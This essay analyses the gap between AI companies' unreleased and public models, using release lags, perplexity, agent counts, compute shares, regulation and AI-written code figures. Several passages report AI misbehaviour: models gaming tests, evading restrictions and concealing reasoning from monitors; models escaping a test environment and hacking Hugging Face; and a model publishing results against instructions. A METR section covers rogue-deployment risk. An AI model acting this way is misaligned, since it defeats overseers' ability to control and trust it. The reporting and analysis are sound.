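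Leaks can show that a model existed even earlier. Mythos became public knowledge before Anthropic was ready, because the company's content management system made files public by default and nobody had changed the setting. Natural 20's *Claude Mythos* reported about 3,000 exposed files, including a polished draft of the announcement. According to SmarterX, Fortune reported the leak and then Anthropic's confirmation that the model existed. Axios, an American news site, also reported before the announcement that Anthropic had privately warned the government about the model, according to NDTV. Natural 20 suggested the leak might have been deliberate, since it came days before an invitation-only meeting of chief executives where Anthropic was to show Mythos for the first time. The motive matters little for dating the model, but a company that leaks on purpose can choose which figures become public.

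OpenAI came closest to publishing the gap itself. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company tracks the log-perplexity of its internal models. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or word fragment, in a text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test data, and the newest models score below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of 40%, and a model scoring 0.76 gives it 47%.

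In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi read OpenAI's graph as showing a large step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one from GPT-6.2 to the next internal model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so the second step is a gap between its public and unreleased models on the company's own scale. Perplexity captures only part of that gap because it measures only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on the graph despite nearly three years of progress between them, because most of that progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step. A company's unreleased model could therefore be much more useful than its public one even if the two had the same perplexity.

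Pachocki listed several of these weaknesses himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, and as models approach it, smaller gains on the scale will correspond to larger leaps in ability. A step of 0.03 may therefore mean more at 0.75 than at 0.90, so a gap in perplexity can't be converted into months at a fixed rate. Companies can still compare scores when they share test data. Microsoft obtained OpenAI's test set, divided text into tokens the same way and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman described this as close to the score of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

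Estimates of what happens inside the companies can go out of date quickly. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. The author published it before Anthropic announced Mythos, and afterwards directed readers to their updated views elsewhere.

### The dated cases

The table gives dates for five unreleased or formerly unreleased models. Most of the lags are minimums because they are measured from the first sign of a model rather than the end of its training.

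| Model | Earliest dated sign | Public status | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | Released March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Leak shortly before 7 April 2026 | Over 40 chosen organisations from April | Not established |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Proof announced in September 2026 | Unreleased, according to Axios on 24 November | Two months or more |
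| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI delayed it on 28 September 2026 | Held back; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Seven weeks from delay to successor |
| Research version of Claude | About 9 October 2026, if work on the proof took six weeks | Unreleased, according to Axios on 24 November | About six weeks or more |

GPT-4 is a useful baseline because it shows that an ordinary development process could produce a lag of half a year. OpenAI held the model for seven months before releasing it and attributed about six of them to making it safer and better behaved. The public had no access during that time except through Microsoft's Bing search engine, which began using GPT-4 a few weeks before the official release. This was two years before studies could clearly show that AI helped with engineering work, so automation can't have caused the delay.

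Mythos Preview is the best documented of the 2026 cases. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, published test results and said it was withholding general access because the model was so good at finding security flaws. It gave access to more than 40 organisations, which could judge the model for themselves. Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release models with similar powers within six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). This is an interested party's forecast about its rivals, and it does not indicate how long Anthropic itself had been using the model.

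People disagree about whether Mythos Preview reflected faster research. A reader who commented on *Over eight months of progress in two* suspected that its gain was a one-time result of training a larger model than before. Opus 4.7 stayed on the old trend, which the reader took as a sign that Mythos had not accelerated the Opus line. But the reader also said Anthropic might have distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos, meaning that it trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. In that case Anthropic would have needed Mythos just to keep Opus on trend. The public scores are consistent with both explanations.

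OpenAI's mathematics model first drew attention in September 2026, when the company announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the unreleased model. Pachocki later wrote that the groundbreaking results began after the company upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. In November the Navier–Stokes proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not finished checking it. The manuscripts are strong evidence that OpenAI had something unusual, but weaker evidence of the size of the gap between the unreleased model and released ones, because OpenAI may have used far more computing power on these problems than any customer would. To isolate the model's contribution, someone would have to give a released model the same problems and computing power.

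GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company calling off a release. OpenAI delayed it on 28 September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, for the Associated Press. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed the decision again on 18 November, along with pauses in internal training. Nobody outside the company has published a test of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the reason for the delay rests on OpenAI's account.

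The research version of Claude produced the most thoroughly checked result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the model. He published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their certification did not cover a more general version that Alpöge also claimed. Eisenstadt and Metz reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had verified the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications.

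The evidence for which model Alpöge used is much weaker than the evidence for the proof. His announcement did not specify the version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg. Later reports describe an internal or research version. The work took about six weeks, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*. If Alpöge used one model throughout, Anthropic had it by early October, but he may have switched to a newer one partway. He has expert knowledge that most users lack, and he steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude outpaced him. The proof therefore shows what a specialist could do with an unreleased model, but not how much worse a specialist would have done with a released one. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began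 trading, which gave the company a commercial reason to welcome the news but has no bearing on whether the proof is valid.

### The Axios report of 24 November

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, Axios published an account of the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. They described systems that outperform any released model in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control in tests, according to Exame (2026). Many employees believed the models were too powerful to release safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. They worried most about two problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game the tests and get around restrictions. The most advanced systems also increasingly conceal their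 reasoning, or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Some of the staff thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. They discussed keeping future frontier models entirely inside the companies. Business Today also described an intermediate option, in which customers would use the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications that don't expose the models' full capabilities.

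The companies confirmed much less than this. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold releases back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic also told Axios that it had postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen security. Neither company announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only a week earlier.

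IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* noted that Axios did not name the employees. Axios had more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely that a few dissidents invented the concern. But the sources may not be typical of several thousand staff, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist. Axios also gave no measure of the gap. Some of what it described has independent support, since OpenAI had already acknowledged that models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. No comparable public evidence supports the claim that matters most here, that the models are far ahead in AI research.

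### What "public" means

Every definition of the gap depends on what the public can use, and by 2026 companies were releasing their models in stages. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but initially reserve the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The release lag is then shorter for ordinary writing or coding tasks than for hacking, even though it is one model with one release date.

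Labs can also lose permission to offer models they have already released. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. By then Anthropic had revoked access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company did not want limited access to be the long-term arrangement. Withdrawing the best public model immediately widens the gap in points, even though nothing has changed inside the labs. By September Anthropic was releasing updated versions of both models.

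An analyst who compares gaps across years therefore needs to define "public" first. For questions about consumers, the relevant date is when anyone can subscribe. For questions about AI research outside the lab that built the model, the date when selected companies get access may matter more, because those companies may include rivals or their suppliers. The two dates nearly coincide for GPT-4 but can be months apart for Mythos Preview.

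### Why a company may hold a model back

Automation mainly changes the term r in the formula for the gap, which is the rate of internal progress, while the usual alternative explanations involve a change in L, the lag. If automation were the only cause, the gap would widen while the lag stayed the same, and public models would start to improve faster after a delay of L. The table shows the pattern to expect under the alternative explanations.

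| Explanation | What it predicts that automation does not |
|---|---|
| Safety testing | The delay varies with dangerous abilities or misbehaviour and ends when safeguards are ready |
| Government limits | Access changes on the date of an order |
| Cost of serving | The company withholds or rations its largest model and sells a smaller one |
| Scarce chips | Releases wait for new data centres, and large training runs slow down too |
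| Secrecy | The company is silent about the model and about its results |

Safety is the reason for delaying releases that has the most direct evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* confirmed that there was preliminary evidence of this. A few weeks later the company released the model with restrictions on its cyber capabilities. GPT-6.1 Astra is another example, because OpenAI said the problem was the model's behaviour. Companies benefit from describing a product as too powerful to release, so their word alone is not conclusive. But OpenAI also paused its own training, which a company that only wanted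 publicity would have little reason to do. Such a pause lowers r, so it narrows the gap over time.

Cost and scarce chips are harder to separate, because the same hardware trains models, runs experiments and answers customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives figures for 2025. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at the start of that year. Training a model with 100 times the computing power of the generation before GPT-4.5, as the old pattern of GPT releases implied, would have tied up around half of them for three months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, 44% of the company's computing power already went to serving customers. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The shortage seems to have made companies train smaller models in 2025, which would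 have kept the gap between released and unreleased models narrow.

Cost may have mattered more in 2026. Customers complained about the price of Fable and Mythos, among other things, and Anthropic responded with the September updates. If Anthropic did distil Opus 4.7 from Mythos, as the commenter speculated, selling the smaller model while limiting access to the larger one would be a normal way to manage costs. It would help to know the price of full public access to Mythos Preview, or how many chips the model needs. Neither cost nor scarcity explains why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell.

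Secrecy explains the shortage of data better than it explains late releases. The companies have announced mathematical results from unreleased models, sometimes within weeks, but they usually withhold scores. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. At Anthropic, thezvi pointed to a legal obstacle: the company was in the quiet period after its share offering until 14 December and could face legal claims over any new number it published.

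Some models stay internal because they were never meant for release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 heavily, although Anthropic said it was one of many exploratory versions the company trains without intending to release them. A company with a larger research budget will train more of these models, and the best of them will tend to be further ahead of its products, even if the delay in releasing those products stays the same.

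Automation could also lengthen the lag if a company decided that a model was worth more to its own researchers than to its customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given that reason for any of the cases above. The motive would be hard to detect, since a company could say it was delaying release for safety and be partly right.

Even a measured rise in r would not show what caused it. OpenAI's loss curve, the record of its perplexity scores, improved steeply in 2026. The company attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It also said that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki expects automation to matter much more soon and thinks an "avalanche" of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027.

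Separating r from L requires a series of dated internal scores. METR had such a series at Anthropic. It included Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. METR's 1.9-fold estimate exceeds the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because of such unreleased models, Infobae reported. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wrote that from public models alone, one could argue there had been a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace.

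## Signs that models are at work inside the companies

An unreleased model speeds up its developer's research only if the staff use it. Suppose two companies each finish training an equally good model in January and release it in July. The first spends the six months testing the model for dangers and lets only the testers use it. The second gives it to 500 researchers in February. Both have the same release lag and the same public-private gap, but only the second company can have used the model to speed up its research.

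That company has deployed its model internally, meaning that its own staff and systems use it for real work. Evaluators testing a model study its output and then discard it, whereas the output of an internally deployed model goes into the company's code, data and decisions, some of which shape the next model. Companies also deploy released models internally, and may give them wider permissions than customers' copies have.

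In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that companies would have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour these companies employ, and a company that used AI to go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more than it could by selling access. Keeping the model inside would also deny it to rivals. The paper pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. Any earlier model it trains would presumably never leave the company.

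In 2025 Stix and colleagues also described how an internal model might differ from the one customers use. It could lack safeguards, like "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. It might have permission to read the company's code, add to it, or run programs on the machines that train its successor. They had no public evidence about such permissions and presented this part as speculation.

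Besides GPT-4, they found only a few cases of early internal use. OpenAI finished its Voice Engine speech model in late 2022, more than a year before making it available. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Meta used a system called TestGen-LLM to write software tests for Instagram and Facebook. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases show that a model existed inside the company, but give little evidence of whether anyone relied on it. Meta's engineers did rely on theirs, but for work on social media apps, not AI. The evidence has improved since then, though it still depends almost entirely on what the companies choose to publish.

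### When internal use began

OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 gives the clearest account of where testing ends and work begins. It describes three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests a model in closed environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, customers get it. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post, staff can give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet, the Slack messaging system, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI has confirmed some of the permissions that Stix and colleagues could only guess at.

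The date of the review between research and internal deployment would be the best starting point for measuring a model's contribution to research. The end of training is too early, because staff may not yet have access, and the release date is too late. If system cards always gave the review date, outsiders could calculate how long a company had used each model before releasing it.

The companies' own statements are usually vaguer. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described "limited internal use" of an unreleased model trained for long-running tasks. The company paused access after seeing failures that its tests had missed, then built new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. The post is good evidence that staff worked with a model the public didn't have, though "limited" could mean a handful of people or several hundred. It also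 shows that internal use can stop and start, so the months between a model's first internal use and its release may overstate how long it contributed.

OpenAI also wrote in November that it monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools, so it must have records it could use to count the agents at work. Anthropic has published such a count.

### How many agents are running

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three kinds of figures that AI companies could publish: how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight figures include the number of agents. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*, for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's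 busiest internal platform at any given moment in August 2026.

Thirty thousand agents running day and night for a month accumulate about 22 million hours, about the same as 140,000 people working full time. But an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's hour, and many agents may be waiting for a program to finish or repeating each other's work. If duplication reduced returns as much as in the earlier example, with an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many agents would speed up progress only fourfold.

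Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August as part of its monitoring, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If they came from the same 30,000 agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds, so on average they were not idle. A separate system that reviews activity afterwards flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this is one to two in every 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The August decisions would then average only two to five per transcript, or three to six minutes of work.

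That calculation is uncertain because the two systems may cover different agents, the billion decisions may be only a sample, and a transcript may record only part of a session. If the figures are comparable, much of the activity consists of short jobs rather than projects that run for days.

The count also doesn't measure autonomy. One researcher might start 50 agents to compare 50 settings of an experiment, tell each exactly what to do and read all the results. Another might give a single agent a vague goal and come back a week later. The single agent works more autonomously but adds only one to the count, while the others add 50. Anthropic's staff do not read most of what the agents do. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A later check flags transcripts, from which staff review only about 50 high-priority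 cases a week. These figures describe only the monitoring system, so they don't show how closely the researchers who started the agents check their work.

A single measurement also can't show a trend. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, and a second count made the same way would be more useful than the first. To compare the two, the platform would also have to stay the same, because staff moving to it from another tool would raise the count without any increase in use.

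### How much computing power they get

Chips that run a company's own agents can't serve customers or run experiments at the same time, so a large allocation to internal use is stronger evidence than enthusiastic statements.

The share of OpenAI's research computing power that runs coding models internally reportedly rose a hundredfold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. Because this is a share, growth in OpenAI's total stock of chips can't explain the rise. At that pace, even a share of only 1% in July 2026 would reach 100% by early 2027, so the growth must slow down soon. A slowdown would not by itself mean that agents had become less useful or that research automation had stalled.

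The rise may reflect more use of AI, but newer models also work on a task for longer and use more computing power each time. Some of the code goes into products. Staff may also use the tools because their employer sells them. The Next Web noted that nearly every OpenAI employee uses Codex, the company's coding agent, compared with about 17% of organisations and under 1% of individuals outside. OpenAI's paper on the subject did not address whether the company encourages its staff to use Codex. None of these explanations is likely to account for a hundredfold rise alone, but together they make it impossible to tell from the rise how much research has increased.

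Anthropic reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. In the part of the research that AI itself drove, the safety share was about 12%. Anthropic published these figures to show its investment in safety, but they also show that AI-driven research used at most about half of the total, assuming that Anthropic counted it as part of that total and defined safety the same way in both figures. If AI-driven research had used more than half, its safety work alone would have exceeded the 6% that the whole company used for safety.

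The percentages don't set a lower limit, because they would also fit a week in which AI-driven research used 5% of the computing power. The upper limit is approximate because Anthropic called its estimates conservative, and a single week may be unusual if a large training run started or ended in it. Monthly figures from each company for the shares of its total computing power that go to its own agents and to customers would be much more informative.

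### Incident reports

The public learned of some unreleased models because something went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents on successive days, one involving Hugging Face and the other a model that published its benchmark results against instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* treated both as examples of the dangers of internal deployment. By the definitions OpenAI published in November, only the second was, because the Hugging Face incident happened during a test of hacking ability, which belongs to the research stage. That incident proves that OpenAI had a more capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that staff were working with it. The incident of 20 September happened during training, and led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

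The model that published its results was the one in limited internal use. Transformer calculated that OpenAI reported the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, so staff had access by mid-May at the latest. OpenAI had also celebrated a mathematical result from the same model in May without mentioning any misbehaviour. When the company withdrew the model, an employee known as Roon wrote that the staff loved it and that taking it down came "at expense to internal acceleration". Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said it later returned to internal use with better safeguards. Roon's remark is the most direct evidence in these disclosures that an unreleased model was speeding up work, but it is one employee's opinion and came without a measurement.

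Incident reports are a biased measure of internal use, because a model appears in them only if it misbehaves, a monitor notices, and the company decides to publish. A lawsuit may reveal more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI and alleged that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, showed a "loss of control". It is unclear how many of the 80 involved models in everyday use, but court proceedings could make internal records public.

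### METR's assessment of four companies

Most of the figures so far come from Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's first risk assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), also covers Google and Meta. It was published in May 2026 and describes the companies between 16 February and 16 March. METR had access to internal models, including their written reasoning, and the companies gave it private information about how they monitored AI and how fast capabilities were improving. METR plans to repeat the exercise. It assessed companies rather than individual models, because an assessment triggered by a release would miss a model the company never releases.

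METR found that AI agents did significant engineering work at the companies. On tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program or making code faster, agents could complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement. This fits the distinction Toner and colleagues drew between research engineers and research scientists.

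The evidence for what agents can do is stronger than the evidence for how much work they were doing. METR assessed their capability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and public information, but relied on what the companies told it about actual use. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so its published findings don't rank them. "Significant" could mean most of the engineering at one company and a modest part of it at another.

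The report was mainly about the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it robust against a determined effort to shut it down. The finding is also indirect evidence that the companies were using agents internally, since the agents could hardly have had the opportunity unless they had already been given considerable access to company systems.

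METR disclosed the concessions it made to get this access. A company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its private information, so the list of four doesn't rule out that others took part and left, or that others had something to hide. Companies could also redact details, and METR reported a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, but the absence of a problem from the report is weak evidence that there was none.

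### What companies have to report

No law or code in the table requires a developer to publish how many agents it runs, how much computing power they use or when staff started working with a new model.

| Law or code | What it asks about internal use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published description of how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and regular risk summaries for a state office | In force |
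| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same description | Takes effect in 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Provisions on internal use, and outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans | Audits start in January 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Risk assessment over a model's whole life, with reports to the EU's AI Office tied mainly to putting a model on the market | Voluntary |

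SB 53 goes furthest, because it specifies when developers must act. They must review whether their safeguards are adequate before they decide to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to cover internal use. SB 53 settles the question they left open by listing internal use separately from deployment, so extensive internal use triggers the review on its own. But the law sets no threshold for "extensively", and the developer decides what counts as extensive.

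The largest developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". An earlier version of the bill would have made these summaries public, according to Transformer, but legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition from companies. A single adviser at the office reviews the summaries. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for such laws, said that they require companies to publish more about their safety practices but set no minimum quality for those practices. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the state has a good account of internal deployment at every large company or almost no information.

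The rules for reporting incidents are narrower still. SB 53's mainly cover death or injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. The policy lawyer Mackenzie Arnold wrote that the Hugging Face breach seemingly would not have had to be reported in California, New York or Illinois. If so, OpenAI chose to disclose the incident from which outsiders learned the most about its unreleased models, and another company could legally keep a similar incident secret.

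The EU's AI Act mostly regulates models on the European market. A recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law, exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or affect people's rights. Under the same recital, the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Lawyers could therefore use the recital to argue either for or against covering a powerful model that a company keeps in-house. The argument for coverage is weaker if the company works outside the EU and never offers the model there.

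Companies have some freedom in how they meet these duties. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both California's law and the EU code. In it, OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. This wording allows an assessment before internal use but doesn't promise one. OpenAI's November post does require a review before internal deployment, but that is company policy and OpenAI can change it.

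*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that once a model is public, customers and researchers notice its faults and companies often respond, but internal use produces no such signals.

For now, outsiders are more likely to learn about internal use from voluntary inspections. Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo, whose 2025 report had to rely on scattered public remarks, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will publish two reports, one on evaluations, internal deployment and how easily misbehaviour can be detected.

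thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, however, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Under METR's earlier arrangement, a company could leave without readers ever knowing it had taken part.

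## Counts of AI-written code and other measures of tool use

AI companies rarely publish how many agents they run, but several publish the share of their code that AI writes, which is easy to quote and reveals few secrets. Almost every AI experiment needs code, so a company whose models write most of its code has automated at least part of its research engineers' work. The size of that part depends on what the company counts as AI-written and what the extra code is for.

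### The published series

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the latest figure in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, puts the share at about 30% in April 2025. The share rose by about 5 points in the first six months, 20 in the next six and 25 in the six after that.

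These figures cover all of Google, not just Google DeepMind, which builds Google's models. Most of Google's engineers use its own Gemini models, while some DeepMind staff may also use Anthropic's Claude Code, as The Decoder noted. In October 2026 Pichai told investors that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used the new Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, which cited the outlet Digit. The article gives no baseline and does not define an error.

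Other companies have published single figures or targets. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta aimed to reach a level similar to Google's by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Its internal target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all engineers committed equal amounts, Meta could meet that target with AI writing just under half of its code. The nearest public equivalents from OpenAI are the Codex usage and computing figures in the previous section.

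Anthropic measures its share of AI-written code more narrowly than most. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026, put Claude's share of merged code (code added to the shared codebase) at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company introduced Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. It calls the result conservative because its tracing has gaps and because the other lines include files that software generates automatically. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code. A spokesperson told Fortune in January that the share was between 70% and 90%. The January and May figures may use different definitions, so they can't show whether the share rose.

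Anthropic also reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. Output reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and then the eightfold figure discussed earlier. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another, but this makes only a modest difference because output rose in just one of those years. It calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

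### What counts as AI-written

An invented example shows how much the definition of AI-written code matters. An engineer merges two changes in a day. For the first, she types 50 lines and accepts another 50 from an autocomplete tool. For the second, an agent writes 300 lines, and she deletes 200 and merges the other 100. The agent also writes a 500-line plotting script, which she runs once and never merges.

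| Definition | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted autocomplete suggestions, as a share of merged lines | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| Merged changes written by an agent | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Merged lines from any AI tool | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| All lines written, merged or not | 850 of 900 | 94% |

A company that changed its definition could report a rise from 25% to 75% while its staff worked as before. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but its phrase "AI-generated and approved by engineers" fits more than one row of the table. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes a similar point about single-use scripts and commands. Its author thinks AI's share of merged lines has some predictive value, but knows of no way to convert that share into a speed-up for engineers.

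Output per person depends on who is counted. Anthropic's chart counts everyone who has written code for the company in the past twelve months. If 100 engineers each merge 100 lines a day, and 50 sales staff then start using Claude to merge 10 lines each, the average falls from 100 lines to 70 even though the company produces more code. If occasional contributors stopped, the average would rise without anyone working faster.

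By studying public code, outsiders can apply one definition of AI-written code to every developer. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. They ran it on more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) by 170,000 developers and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. The estimate depends on how well the classifier tells AI code from human code, and telling them apart may become harder as models improve.

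*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at code closer to AI research, in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests (proposed code changes) showed traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Frontier companies also keep their most important code private, so the 17% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 80%.

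### Shares close to 100%

Even a well-defined share doesn't show how much more code a company produces. Let s be AI's share and h the amount of code people still write themselves, relative to what they wrote before AI. Total output, relative to the old level, is then

M = h/(1 − s).

With an AI share of 75%, total output has quadrupled if people write as much code as before (h = 1) and is unchanged if they write a quarter as much. At Anthropic, output has grown eightfold (M = 8) and the AI share is above 80% (s > 0.8), so h is at most 1.6. These figures are consistent with engineers writing as much code as before while Claude adds seven times that amount, but also with engineers having almost stopped writing code. Part of h isn't human work, because it includes automatically generated files.

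The share of code written by AI becomes less informative as it rises. A company that goes from 90% to 99% gains only nine points, but if people kept writing the same amount of code, its total output would have grown tenfold. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told Fortune in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code, so his share can't rise further even if later models are more capable.

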